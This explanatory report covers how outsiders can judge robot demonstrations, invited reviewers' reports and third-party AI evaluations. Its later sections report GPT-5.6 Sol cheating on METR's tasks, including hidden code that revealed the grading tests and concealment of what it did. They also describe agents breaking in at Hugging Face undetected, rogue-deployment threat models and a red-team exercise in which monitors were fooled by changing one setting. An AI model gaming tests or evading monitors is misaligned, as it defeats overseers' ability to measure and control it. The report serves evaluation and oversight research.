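Many robot makers still don't say whether a person is controlling the robot. On 28 October 2026, Token Runner checked ten videos from six companies to see whether the maker stated, in the video or on its page about it, that the robot was acting by itself.

| What the maker stated | Videos | Makers |
|---|---|---|
| The robot was autonomous | 3 | Figure |
| Labels on part of the video | 1 | AGIBOT |
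| Nothing about autonomy | 5 | Boston Dynamics (3), Unitree, UBTECH |
| Not checked | 1 | 1X |

No maker said that a person was steering a robot. An outsider should be more suspicious of an unlabelled video if its maker usually labels autonomous ones. Suppose half of a maker's videos show robots acting alone, and it never puts an "autonomous" label on the other half. If it labels nine in ten of its autonomous videos, an unlabelled one has only a 9% chance of being autonomous. If it labels just one in ten, the chance is 47%, so the missing label is almost no evidence that a person was steering.

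Unitree marked a post in September 2026 "Fully Autonomous" but put no such label on the launch film for its H2-X robot the next month. The missing label is a reason to wonder whether a person was steering the robot, though Token Runner could not confirm this either way. 1X was more helpful when it launched NEO in 2025. The reviewer Marques Brownlee noted that 1X had labelled the two scenes in which the robot acted alone, answering the door and putting away dishes. Viewers could then guess that people had steered the robot in the other scenes.

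Labels are only the maker's word, and some makers have looked for stronger evidence. In May 2026 Figure broadcast its robots sorting packages live. The robots had to find the barcode on each package and place the package on a conveyor belt with the barcode facing down. Figure planned to run for eight hours but kept going. TechRepublic's *Figure Humanoid Robots Sort Packages Non-Stop in 24/7 Demo* quotes Figure's chief executive, Brett Adcock, as announcing more than 24 hours of autonomous operation "without failure". Noqta (2026) reports that, by the company's count, the total eventually reached 200 hours and about 249,560 packages, or one every 2.9 seconds.

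A long live broadcast shows how fast the robots work and largely settles whether the footage was edited or failed attempts were hidden. It does much less to show whether people were steering the robots. TechRadar's *Figure AI streamed humanoid robots sorting packages for 8 hours straight* reports that some viewers doubted what they saw. Figure denied any teleoperation, and there is no particular reason to disbelieve it, but a few operators working shifts could have produced the same footage. An independent inspector on site could have settled the matter better than another hundred hours of video.

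Adcock's "without failure" also needs a definition. humanoid.guide's *Figure AI humanoids demonstrate 24-hour sorting in livestream* describes barcodes facing the wrong way and a package knocked off. These are not failures if the word means that the robots stopped working, but a warehouse operator would count them. If the robots misplaced 1% of the packages, they made about 2,500 mistakes, and the company's total does not show whether the real figure was higher or lower. The roboticist Ayanna Howard also pointed out that the task was narrow. The broadcast was good evidence that the robots could keep doing one job for a long time, which short films had never shown, but it showed little about what else they could do.

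### Demonstrations with a success rate

Google DeepMind reported a 96% success rate when it announced its Gemini Robotics 2.5 model in November 2026. With Mercedes-Benz and the robot maker Apptronik, it put Apollo 2 humanoid robots on working production lines in Hungary and Germany, where they picked loose metal brackets from a bin and sorted them into containers in the order the line needed. Gasgoo's *Google Upgrades Robot "Brain," Mercedes-Benz Plant Tests Achieve 96% Success Rate* (2026) gives the figure and notes that the project is still a proof of concept.

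The trial is much better evidence than a film of one robot picking up one bracket, particularly because it took place on real lines. But 宋 (2026) points out in the Chinese news report *谷歌，上线最强机器人模型* that Google did not disclose the number of attempts, how long the task took or the speed of the line. The robots' true success rate could plausibly be from 80% to 99% if they succeeded in 24 of 25 attempts, but is probably between 95% and 97% if they succeeded in 960 of 1,000.

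It also matters whether the 96% refers to brackets or containers. Suppose it is the chance of placing one bracket correctly, and each container needs ten. If mistakes are independent, the robot will fill only about two thirds of the containers without an error (0.96 to the tenth power is 0.66). If 96% is the share of containers filled without an error, the robot is far more useful. A factory manager would also want to know whether a mistake takes a worker two seconds to fix or stops the line.

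The task was favourable, though Google did not hide this. Apptronik's chief executive said that the model had improved markedly after a few weeks of further training, and that its performance had dropped only slightly on the real production line. For other tasks, 智东西's *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026) lists success rates of 93% for closing a toolbox, 75% for taking down a hanging mug and putting it on a table, and 52% for sweeping rubbish into a dustpan. An outsider should therefore read the 96% as a result for sorting brackets after special preparation.

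An outside tester can answer more of the seven questions. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) put general-purpose language models in control of a simulated humanoid and gave them ten tasks. A model had five practice episodes on each task and could keep only the notes and code it wrote. It was then tested in ten new scenes, with different rooms, lighting and details. Artificial Analysis chose the tasks, defined success for each and counted every scored episode. To pass the coffee-making task, for example, the robot had to get at least 150 ml of water through the dripper and spill no more than 5%.

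The best model, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 episodes. Forty of those successes came from four tasks it completed every time: playing a toy piano, adding on an abacus, fitting a part on a conveyor and walking to a goal. On the other six tasks it succeeded in 21 of 60 episodes, or 35%. All the models together got only five dishes into a dishwasher rack in 90 episodes, and no model ended an episode with any laundry in the washing machine. A company could have made its model look faultless by filming only the piano task, and a rival could have made the same model look incompetent by filming only the laundry.

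Artificial Analysis also gave Astra a score of 71 out of 100, which is ten points higher than its success rate because unfinished tasks could earn partial credit.

The main limitation of this test is that it doesn't show how the models would do with a real robot, since simulators simplify friction, soft objects and worn parts. Ten episodes per task are also too few to establish reliability. A model with a true success rate of 75% would still succeed in all ten episodes in about one of every 18 such tests. Better elicitation might also raise the success rate.

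### What a demonstration can prove

Defenders of demonstrations rightly argue that one genuine success shows that something is possible, and that a prototype shows where a technology is heading before anyone can measure its reliability. Nobody would have learned much from the success rate of the Wright brothers' first aeroplane. Outsiders who dismiss every staged film will miss some real advances, possibly until the product is on sale.

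Tesla's 2016 film passes this test better than its critics might expect. In October 2020 the company began giving selected customers software that could drive on city streets under supervision. In June 2025 it opened a small robotaxi service in Austin, Texas, with an employee in the passenger seat. The same month it released a film of a car driving from its factory to a buyer's home with nobody inside. That trip included streets, a highway and a parking place, much like the one in the 2016 film, so anyone who had watched the first film and concluded that cars would never do this was wrong.

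However, the second film came almost nine years after the first. Waymo had been offering the public driverless rides in Phoenix since October 2020, so the 2016 film was also a poor guide to which company would do so first. The film was right about the direction of the technology, but it was least useful to buyers, who needed to know what their own cars would be able to do. Tesla was then selling an option called "Full Self-Driving Capability" for $3,000 on top of its other driver-assistance package. In January 2025 Musk conceded that Tesla would have to replace the computers of owners who had bought the option, even in cars built years after the film.

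The delay can be much shorter. Google took about five months to get from its edited Gemini film to a real-time prototype. Robots are now improving quickly too. On five benchmarks that Playground tracks, the share of tasks that the best system completes at least 80% of the time rose from 17% to 25% in a year, then to 43% in the three months to November 2026. A robot that needs a hidden operator this year may not need one next year, and viewers can't tell from a film whether the robot needs one.

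The defence also depends on the system really having done what it appeared to do. In 2018 the start-up Nikola released a film of its electric truck moving along a road. The truck could not drive under its own power, and Nikola had let it roll down a hill, so the film was no evidence that the company could build a working truck. At Tesla's event, the guests did see proof that a robot's hand can pour a drink. But a person was guiding the hand, so watching it could not show them whether software could do the same.

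## Judging reports by invited analysts and reviewers

Companies also invite outsiders to see a system in person or try it before release. Unlike people watching a film, these guests can ask questions and look where they like. But the company picks the guests, and many of them hope to be invited again.

### How an invited visit works

The host normally decides when and where guests see the system, which tasks it performs for them and which employees they meet. The host may also pay some of their costs. Willison (2025), a developer who blogs about AI, discloses what he receives from companies, and the terms vary a good deal. When Microsoft previewed a coding tool, it paid for his flight, hotel and some dinners, but not for his time. NVIDIA sent him a desktop AI computer to review. It set an *embargo*, a date before which he could not publish, but did not ask for any say in what he wrote.

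Embargoes give reviewers time to test a product without racing each other to publish. They also mean the first reviews all come from reviewers the company invited and appear on the same day as the company's announcement.

A company can get favourable reports without asking for praise if it stops inviting people who criticise it. The public may then hear mostly from people who like its products, even if every one of them writes honestly.

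Guests differ in who pays them and in what a harsh report could cost them:

| Guest | Who usually pays them | What they risk by criticising the host |
|---|---|---|
| Financial analyst at a broker | The broker, which earns commissions from investors | Meetings with managers, which those investors want |
| Industry analyst | Organisations that buy technology, and often the vendors too | The vendor's business |
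| Journalist | A news outlet | Interviews and early access |
| Influencer | Advertisers, and sometimes the host | Sponsorship and the goodwill of the host's fans |
| Early tester | An employer or their own customers, and sometimes the host | A head start on the next model |

Industry analysts have the most direct conflict of interest of the first three groups, because a vendor they rate may also be buying their advice. Influencers range from independent reviewers to people hired to advertise. In August 2026 OpenAI took several influencers to a luxury property in upstate New York. Сизов (2026), in *Блогерів, що взяли участь в PR заході OpenAI, розкритикували їхні підписники*, a Ukrainian version of a TechCrunch report, describes farm-to-table dinners, beekeeping and classes on using OpenAI's products. 24matins' *OpenAI mise sur les influenceurs pour promouvoir ChatGPT* (2026) reports that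 Instagram posts labelled as ChatGPT partnerships rose from 61 in June to 141 in August. Outsiders should treat such posts as advertisements. Early testers are more useful, because many build software with these models and know how to find their faults.

### What analysts learn on a bus tour

Finance offers good evidence on whether visits inform guests or bias them. Bradley, Jame and Williams (2024), in *Sell-side Bus Tours*, studied 733 bus tours that brokers ran between 2013 and 2019. On these tours, a broker's analyst takes investors to several companies, usually in the same industry, where they see the plants and meet junior employees as well as top managers. The average tour lasted 2.4 days and covered six companies, and the full sample includes 1,395 companies.

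The "hosting analyst" in this study is the broker's analyst who organises the tour, and who needs the companies to agree to it. Bradley and colleagues compared hosting analysts with other analysts who covered the same companies:

| What they measured | Period | Result for hosting analysts |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all changes to earnings forecasts for the company | Two weeks after the tour | Rose by 1.25 percentage points from about 5%, or by a quarter |
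| Accuracy of annual earnings forecasts | Six months after | Improved by 0.9% of the gap between the largest and smallest errors |
| Recommendation, on a five-step scale from "strong buy" to "strong sell" | Three months before | 0.13 of a step more favourable |
| Return implied by the analyst's price target | Three months before | 0.86 percentage points higher |
| How often the company beat the analyst's quarterly earnings forecast | Three months before | 2 percentage points more often |

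The gain in accuracy was real but small. If analysts' forecasts of a company's earnings per share were off by 10 to 50 cents, a tour would improve the host's forecast by less than half a cent. The gain probably came from the visit itself, because hosts showed no similar improvement in the six months before a tour. Their forecasts also didn't improve after *roadshows*, in which a company's managers travel to meet investors, often without the analyst in the room.

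The favourable recommendations look more like an attempt to please managers than like sincere enthusiasm, because they came with low earnings forecasts. Analysts may prefer to visit companies they admire, which would be an innocent explanation for the high ratings, but they would then presumably expect those companies to earn more. Bradley and colleagues found that hosting analysts forecast *lower* earnings for the next quarter than their rivals did. Managers like high ratings, and they also like low forecasts, which make it easier for the company to announce that it has beaten expectations.

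The same visit can therefore be associated with more biased ratings beforehand and better-informed forecasts afterwards. Before the tour, a good rating may help the analyst persuade the company to take part. Afterwards, the analyst has seen the plant and can improve an earnings forecast, which investors can eventually check. An outsider can use the revised forecast while discounting the rating. The flattery may continue after the tour, however, since Bradley and colleagues tested for it only beforehand.

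Bradley and colleagues cite a 1999 study of a similar conflict of interest, in which Michaely and Womack found that analysts were too optimistic about companies when their employers wanted investment banking business. In 2003 American regulators reached a settlement that stopped banks from tying analysts' pay to that business. In the 2013–2019 data, analysts rated their employers' upcoming banking clients only 0.04 of a step more favourably than other analysts did. Before a roadshow, the difference was 0.29 of a step. Bradley and colleagues conclude that analysts exchanged one bias for another. That is plausible, but their data begin ten years after the settlement, so we can't tell from them whether the second bias is new.

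Visits to AI companies may teach guests less than these tours did. Tours were more common at companies with physical assets to look at, and an AI company's most important asset is a trained model. A visitor to a data centre can confirm that it is full of chips, but not that the model running on them is any good. Talking to the researchers might help more. Bradley and colleagues suggest that a tour of a biotechnology company could be worthwhile because visitors can talk to its researchers, even if its laboratories reveal little.

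### Two reports on the same evening

Several financial analysts attended Tesla's October 2024 event, where staff remotely helped the Optimus robots. Tesla also gave guests short rides in its planned robotaxi, the Cybercab. McKenna (2024), in *Elon Musk’s robotaxi event proves a flop, driving Tesla shares down 7%*, quotes two of the notes that analysts sent to clients the next morning.

Analysts from Wells Fargo were disappointed. They pointed out that the rides were closely controlled and took place on a film set, and compared them to a slow, short amusement park ride. They had expected more because Waymo was already providing 100,000 rides a week in major cities. Dan Ives of Wedbush, a well-known Tesla enthusiast, agreed that Tesla had given too few details. But he "strongly" disagreed that the evening was a disappointment, because he had seen the Cybercab himself and noticed "massive improvements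 in Optimus".

The two notes largely agree about what happened. Wells Fargo's analysts also thought the robots were the best part of the evening. They differ mainly in what they compare Tesla with. Wells Fargo compared Tesla's cars with a rival's working service, which is the right comparison for judging readiness. Ives was impressed by how far Tesla had come in the three years since its "robot" was a dancer in a costume. But talking to a robot with a hidden operator could not show him how much its software had improved.

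Tesla's shares fell by more than 7% the next morning, but investors had also wanted a business plan, so the fall did not reflect only their view of the technology. The Wells Fargo note shows that invited analysts can still be critical. But its most damaging point was Waymo's 100,000 rides a week, which an analyst could have looked up without attending the event.

### Guests at the robotaxi launch

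Tesla opened its robotaxi service in Austin on 22 June 2025, after what Condon (2025) calls years of "empty pledges". Only invited people could ride. Karan Singh, in *Tesla Robotaxi Sends Out More Invites*, describes the first day's guests as a curated group of about 20 influencers. Sherwood News names some of the company's biggest fans among them. According to Tesla North's *Tesla Starts Sending Out Invites for Robotaxi Launch in Austin* (2025), guests could bring one adult and travel within a limited area between 6 a.m. and midnight.

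Ives was a guest again. According to Fortune (2025), he told clients that the robotaxis had "exceeded our expectations" and repeated his advice to buy the shares. But before the launch he had already written that AI could add $1 trillion to Tesla's value within a few years. His favourable note is weak evidence, because he might well have written much the same after a mediocre ride.

The most informative reports came from fans who filmed their trips. Rob Maurer, a former host of a podcast about Tesla, was in a car that began a left turn, swerved back and briefly drove in the lane for oncoming traffic. Two other guests had to walk to find their car because it would not pick them up on the main road. InsideEVs' *'Tesla Knows How To Use Them'* criticizes Tesla for leaving out journalists who might have been more critical, but its author was surprised by how many influencers pointed out faults.

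A rough calculation shows why a fan's complaint deserves so much weight. Suppose a fan would praise a good service 95% of the time and a poor one 70% of the time, while a sceptic would praise a good one 60% of the time and a poor one 10% of the time. If everyone who doesn't praise the service complains about it, the likelihood ratios are:

| Guest | Praise, as evidence that the service is good | Complaint, as evidence that it is poor |
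|---|---|---|
| Fan | 1.4 | 6 |
| Sceptic | 6 | 2.25 |

A company that invites fans gets more praise, but each favourable report is weaker evidence. Even twenty such reports may be weak evidence together, because the guests rode in the same few cars on the same day and watched each other's broadcasts.

Tesla published no official figures for the first day, but Elluswamy, the engineer who had testified about the 2016 film, posted a photograph of a control-room screen that showed 112 rides and 499 miles. If Maurer's was the only car that strayed into the wrong lane, that is one incident in 112 rides, or about one every eight weeks for someone who takes two rides a day. The true rate could easily be higher or lower, because one incident is too few to estimate it and guests may not have filmed every ride. Serious crashes are far too rare to judge from 499 miles, even if every ride had gone perfectly.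 The guests could report whether the service was pleasant and whether it made obvious mistakes, but they could not establish that it was safe.

### Early access to GPT-5

In July 2025 OpenAI invited five developers, including Willison, to its headquarters to try GPT-5 before its release. They had to sign a confidentiality agreement and let OpenAI use footage of them. OpenAI paid them for a couple of hours of their time, and a professional crew filmed them experimenting with the model for a video that went on YouTube. The testers were therefore both reviewing the product and appearing in its publicity.

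Willison then used GPT-5 for two weeks. In *GPT-5* (2025), his launch-day review, he called it his new favourite model and wrote that it rarely made mistakes but was not a dramatic departure from earlier models. Another of the five, Theo Browne, who makes videos about programming, was much more enthusiastic.

Many ordinary users had a worse experience. Axios' *OpenAI's big GPT-5 launch gets bumpy* (2025) reports that users soon complained that the model struggled with basic tasks and that they could no longer choose older models. Some people accused Browne of being a shill. According to Birchtree's *Don't learn the wrong lesson*, he replied that the GPT-5 on sale differed from the one he had tested.

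Some evidence supports his explanation. ChatGPT used software called a *router* to decide which version of GPT-5 would answer each request. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, admitted in a statement Willison quoted that the router had broken for part of launch day, which made GPT-5 seem "way dumber". So invited testers and customers could reach different verdicts without anyone being biased. This excuses the testers, but it is less help to their readers, who wanted to know about the product they would actually get.

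The setting may also have influenced Browne. Birchtree's author thinks that joining in a launch amplifies whatever enthusiasm a tester already has, and admits to feeling the same effect when recording a podcast at an Apple conference. Birchtree's author, who was not one of the five, found the model "pretty good" and better at coding than GPT-4o, but still preferred a Claude model for programming. That assessment is closer to Willison's measured review than to Browne's excitement or the angriest complaints.

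The public's first reactions were not a reliable standard either. Users were annoyed about losing a familiar model and about temporary usage limits, but these complaints don't show what GPT-5 could do. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* argues that release day is the worst day to review a model, because reviewers know too little about it. An invited reviewer who has had a model for two weeks may know more than a customer who has had it for an hour, if both are using the same system.

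### How to read a guest's report

An outsider who reads a report by an invited guest can take four steps:

1. Look for payment and terms. A good disclosure covers money, travel, gifts, the embargo and whether the host could change the text. Willison's note on the NVIDIA computer deals with most of this in a sentence. If a report has no disclosure, the reader cannot tell whether the guest received nothing or left it out. A disclosure doesn't remove bias, but it helps the reader to decide how much to allow for.
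2. Separate what the guest saw from what the host told them. A passenger in a robotaxi can see it cross a yellow line. They cannot see whether someone in a control room is ready to take over, and Fortune could not establish whether Tesla's staff were ever steering the cars remotely. On that point, a guest who calls the car driverless is repeating the company's claim.
3. Prefer guests who have criticised a host and received another invitation. Their record suggests that they are willing to find fault and that the host puts up with it. The host may tolerate only mild criticism, however, and its harshest critics may have dropped off the list. Reviewers with several hosts are also safer, because they can afford to lose one. Willison has had previews from Anthropic, Microsoft and NVIDIA as well as OpenAI.
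4. Compare the report with what uninvited people find, after checking that they used the same version. With GPT-5 this was possible within a day. It took longer with the robotaxi, because Tesla's second wave of invitations also went to its fans. If a company never releases a system, there will be no uninvited users to compare with, and the outsider will need someone who can test it more thoroughly than a guest can.

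## Judging an outside evaluation: what the evaluator could test

Third-party evaluators such as METR and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, can do more than invited guests. They usually run the model themselves, for days or weeks, on tasks they have chosen. But they need the company's permission to test a model before its launch, and the company sets the terms in an *access agreement*. This covers what the evaluator can do with the model, what the company will tell them about it, and how long they have.

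In *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) classify evaluations by these three kinds of access. They worry most about *false negatives*, which are tests that miss a dangerous capability the model has.

### Access to the model

Researchers describe access as black-box, grey-box or white-box, depending on how far the evaluator can see inside the model. They sometimes add "outside-the-box" access, meaning information about how the company built, tested and uses the model.

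| Access | What the evaluator can do | What they may still miss |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Send prompts and read the answers, sometimes with the model's written reasoning | Behaviour that only rare prompts set off, and abilities that the model hides or that need further training to bring out |
| Grey-box | Also see how probable the model found each word, observe some of its internal signals, and train it further on their own data | Hidden behaviour that leaves no trace in the signals they can see |
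| White-box | Also read and change everything inside the model, and design their own training methods | How the company protects the model and what its staff use it for |
| Outside-the-box | Learn about the training data, safeguards, internal test results and tools | Anything the company does not know or does not tell them |

Some forms of black-box access are much more useful to an evaluator than others. If an evaluator asks the ordinary version of a model how to make a weapon and it refuses, they can't tell whether it could have answered. A company can solve this by supplying a "helpful-only" version, which it has not trained to refuse. It can also switch off the filters that screen prompts and answers. Seeing the model's reasoning helps too, because it may show that the model is underperforming on purpose.

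The main weakness of black-box testing is that nobody can try every prompt. A model may have a *backdoor*, a behaviour that appears only after a particular trigger such as a code word, and an evaluator who never enters the trigger will never see it. Rare successes are also easy to miss. If a model succeeds at a dangerous task once in every 500 attempts, an evaluator who makes 100 attempts has an 82% chance of seeing only failures (0.998^100 ≈ 0.82). Criminals who make 10,000 attempts between them should expect about 20 successes.

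Grey-box access helps with this problem if the task has a short answer. The evaluator can look up the probability the model gave to the dangerous answer instead of waiting for the model to produce it. This works less well for a task with thousands of steps, because the model could succeed in countless ways. Further training is more useful there. If a little extra practice makes a model good at a task it had seemed unable to do, the model probably already had most of the ability.

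With white-box access, evaluators can look for internal signs of deception and change the model's internal state to see whether hidden abilities emerge. Charnock and colleagues report that these methods have worked best at uncovering harmful behaviour in open-weight models, whose internals anyone can examine. In January 2026 they knew of no outside evaluator who had tried these methods on a closed model.

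### Information about the model

An evaluator can use a company's information to decide where to look and to check whether a result makes sense. If the evaluator's score is far below the company's own, for instance, the evaluator has probably done something wrong and can try again. Charnock and colleagues divide this information into training data, the settings and tools the company uses to run the model, internal test results, and safeguards.

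METR has come to depend heavily on such information. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) describes a checklist that OpenAI answered for the evaluation of GPT-5. The answers made METR more confident that its measurements were not misleading. When evaluating Claude Mythos 5.1 in September 2026, METR (2026) relied mainly on Anthropic's information and on background about earlier models, and supplemented these with its own tests. Anthropic supplied scores on 212 benchmarks, answered a questionnaire and let METR interview one employee.

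An evaluator with 212 scores knows far more than one with none, but if the company produced all 212, the evaluator's conclusion is less independent than it looks. Brundage and colleagues therefore grade audits on four levels by how much the auditor takes on trust. They put the best current practice at the lowest level, while an auditor at the highest could rule out any serious deception by the company. They think the methods for the top two levels do not exist yet.

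Sometimes an evaluator can run a model but lacks the developer's private information about it. METR lists evaluations of models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba in which the companies took no part. The developers had published the models, so METR could run them without permission, but it had no private test results to compare with its own.

### Time

miclchen collected the testing times that companies and evaluators have made public, using an AI model to do the research and then spot-checking its work. The table gives some of these times, with two more from METR's own reports.

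| Model | Launch | Evaluator | Testing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | METR | 7 days |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | METR | 3 weeks |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | METR | 2 weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | UK AI Security Institute | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | UK AI Security Institute | 3 working days |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | SecureBio, which tests for biological risks | 8 days |
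| Claude Mythos 5.1 | September 2026 | METR | 10 business days |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | September 2026 | METR | 10 business days |

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI describes at least 20 business days (four weeks) as appropriate for most evaluations of serious risks. None of the tests in the table lasted that long. Many companies do not disclose testing times, so these tests may not be typical.

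In a week or two, evaluators can run tests they already have and find obvious problems. They usually can't design new tests, build a scaffold that suits the model or repeat a run that went wrong. A bug in the test may then look like a weakness in the model. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, received its first version of Claude Opus 4.6 on 24 January 2026, 12 days before the launch. It decided that the experiments it needed would take too long to develop, and gave no formal assessment. Declining to give one was more useful to outsiders than a hurried report that found no problems would have been, because nobody could mistake it for reassurance.

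Giving an evaluator more time can delay the launch. Starting four weeks early also makes the evaluator more likely to test a checkpoint that differs from the final one. Deeper access can make up for some lost time, since an evaluator who can see the model's probabilities needs fewer runs. But Charnock and colleagues think that no amount of one kind of access fully replaces another. For example, a black-box tester may miss a backdoor even with the complete list of training data.

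### Three levels of access

Charnock and colleagues combine the three kinds of access into levels that companies and evaluators could name in their reports:

- Access Level 1 is black-box access with minimal information, though the evaluator should learn a fair amount about the safeguards. It includes a helpful-only version, the model's reasoning and at least 20 business days. They think it may suit a small update or a model that poses little risk.
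- Access Level 2 adds grey-box access and more detail about how the company ran its own tests, also for at least 20 business days. It may suit a model that is much more capable than the last one.
- Access Level 3 adds white-box access, full internal test reports and more than 20 business days. It may suit a very large jump in capability, or a launch that depends on the result.

The EU code requires "appropriate" access without defining it, and Charnock and colleagues try to define it with their levels. They admit that the code can be read in other ways. They also think companies could already offer Level 2 safely, but every evaluation in the table of testing times was too short even for Level 1. An outsider who reads that independent experts tested a model before launch should assume that the testers had black-box access and less than a month, unless the report says otherwise.

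### GPT-5.6 Sol

An evaluator can have good access and still get an unclear result, as METR did when it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. OpenAI provided the final checkpoint, so METR knew it was testing the version that went on sale. OpenAI also provided a "railfree" variant without the usual restrictions, the model's unedited reasoning, a guide to setting up OpenAI's own scaffold, and answers to a questionnaire about risk. METR published its findings after OpenAI reviewed and approved the text.

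METR tried to measure the model's time horizon, the length of task at which it succeeds half the time. But the model cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same scaffold. METR counts a model as cheating if it exploits a bug in the test or uses a method the task forbids. In one task, the model hid code in its early submissions that revealed the tests METR would use to mark its work. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

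The time horizon depended almost entirely on how METR counted these attempts:

| How METR counted cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, which is METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Not at all (METR discarded the attempts) | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | More than 270 hours | None given, as the tasks cannot reliably measure horizons this long |

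The figures differ so much because they treat cheating differently. Suppose a model makes ten attempts at long tasks. It succeeds honestly in two, fails honestly in three and cheats in five. Its success rate is 20% if cheating counts as failure, 40% if the tester discards those attempts, and 70% if cheating counts as success. The time horizon is the task length at which the success rate falls to 50%, so these tasks are beyond the model's horizon under the first two methods and within it under the third.

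Counting cheating as failure assumes that the model could not have done the task honestly, and counting it as success assumes that it could, but a cheating attempt is not evidence of which is true. Discarding these attempts avoids both assumptions, but it left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that mattered most. The resulting interval rules out very little because it runs up to 11,400 hours, or about five and a half years of full-time work.

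METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. A customer might still find 11.3 hours the most useful, because work that breaks the customer's rules is a failure whatever the model could have done instead. An official who wants to know what the model could do if it tried should worry that 11.3 hours is much too low.

METR nevertheless concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far ahead of other leading models and could not fully automate AI research. It relied on other test scores from OpenAI and on the long-term trend in AI progress. That argument is reasonable, but outsiders should not treat it as an independent measurement.

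OpenAI's monitoring had caught the model cheating and hiding what it had done, and OpenAI had told METR about these incidents. This also partly reassured METR, which thought that OpenAI would probably notice worse problems too. The following month, OpenAI's monitoring missed its agents' break-in at Hugging Face. METR had warned that models might learn to evade monitoring, and that nobody could check this without deep access to a company's internal systems.

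### When the tests are too easy

Seven months before the evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR measured a time horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, with a range of 75 to 350 minutes. That range was wide but still informative. Since then, models' abilities have begun to exceed what the tests can measure. In June 2026, METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks to find out quickly what the model could not do. The model solved some that no public model had solved in METR's tests, and METR could not establish an upper limit on its abilities.

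METR judged that Mythos 5 probably could not fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks, but said a more confident assessment would need more time, more tests and more information from the developer. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities are also becoming harder to measure. An outsider should therefore check whether a model failed a good share of the tasks in a test, because passing nearly all of them reveals little about its limits.

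### Claude Opus 5.5

In September 2026, METR (2026) used five tasks to test Claude Opus 5.5. One was a restricted version of a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, and another tested reasoning about conceptual arguments. METR wanted to know whether the model would dramatically speed up AI research at Anthropic if staff used it at that time, and whether AI had already dramatically sped up that research while Anthropic was developing the model.

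Test scores are indirect evidence on the first question, because a company's research involves much more than five tasks. They are even weaker evidence on the second, which is about what had already happened inside Anthropic. METR called its evaluation preliminary and said it had not tried to check whether Anthropic was complying with its own risk thresholds, or whether the model behaved as its developers intended.

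Anthropic reported in its *System Card* (2026) that Opus 5.5 was far from able to replace its researchers, that its internal measures did not show AI doubling the pace of development in a sustained way, and that external testing was consistent with its assessment. This agreement is some evidence for the assessment, since a model that could replace Anthropic's researchers would probably have done extraordinarily well on METR's tasks. But ten days of testing could not have shown whether AI had made the company 1.5 or 2.5 times as fast.

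METR could estimate the speed-up only after its 11 weeks with Anthropic's private data. Its central estimate was a doubling, but Lorica notes that the figure ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 when METR included other companies' models. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI. If that means 80% of the extra speed, AI alone made Anthropic about 1.8 times as fast, which is consistent with the company's report that AI had not produced a sustained doubling.

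The deeper access gave outsiders an estimate to compare with Anthropic's claim and showed how uncertain that estimate was. METR's (2026) short evaluation of another model, Claude Mythos 5.2, referred readers to the 11-week study for a broader view, because METR had seen much more internal information during that study.

### The Frontier Risk Report

Most evaluations cover one model just before its launch, but METR examined companies for its first Frontier Risk Report. In February and March 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to private information, including how their staff used AI. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) summarises the findings.

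METR wanted to know whether AI agents could start a *rogue deployment*, a group of agents that runs without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that agents inside the companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small one, but that they could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation or kept it running if the company seriously tried to shut it down. METR expected harder-to-stop deployments to become much more plausible within months.

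METR used six benchmarks and eight open-ended challenges, including one to hack METR's own infrastructure. Agents could finish software projects that would take experts days or weeks if progress was easy to check. They did much worse when they needed stealth, strategic judgement or an understanding of how an opponent would react, all of which an agent would need to hide a large rogue deployment.

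METR could not have reached this conclusion from public products alone, and it says its access let it drop caveats that earlier projects had needed. Its *Progress Report* is partly addressed to donors, so its description of the work as the most rigorous of its kind should be discounted somewhat. The conclusion also depends in part on what the companies told METR. For example, METR thought monitoring the agents' reasoning was likely to work, partly because the companies said they had not deliberately trained that reasoning to look readable.

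### Embedded assessments

As part of the same project, a METR researcher worked inside Anthropic for three weeks and tried to defeat the software that monitors its AI agents. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) calls this the first *embedded assessment* of an AI developer. In such an assessment, independent evaluators get roughly an employee's access to a company's systems, staff and documents, and they usually work in its offices.

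The researcher played the part of a misbehaving AI agent and disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort. One flaw was in how Anthropic's software identified the source of its agents' activity. The researcher could change a single setting to make the software misclassify that activity, and Anthropic was then much less likely to monitor it. METR thought the flaw would have been very hard to spot without knowing Anthropic's infrastructure. Someone testing only the model from outside could not have found it, because it was in the monitoring software.

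METR did not conclude that current models could easily escape. The researcher had planned the attacks in private notes, and METR thought that monitors reading those notes would have caught the attacks almost at once. Current models have to write out their reasoning to solve hard problems, and monitors can read it. This argument is good as long as models still need to reason in words and do so honestly.

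An embedded evaluator can also investigate unexpected findings. If a log looks incomplete, they can ask the engineer who built the system, then compare the answer with what the system does. A company could build a copy of its systems for evaluators to test remotely, but they would struggle to confirm that it was accurate, and it would soon be out of date.

Working on site does not guarantee enough access, however. In the summer of 2026, METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face break-in. They could ask staff how the data was compiled, and they requested a fuller set of transcripts when the original set was limited. But they could not question the model involved or look directly at the relevant infrastructure data. There was also so much material that they had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often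 unreliable.

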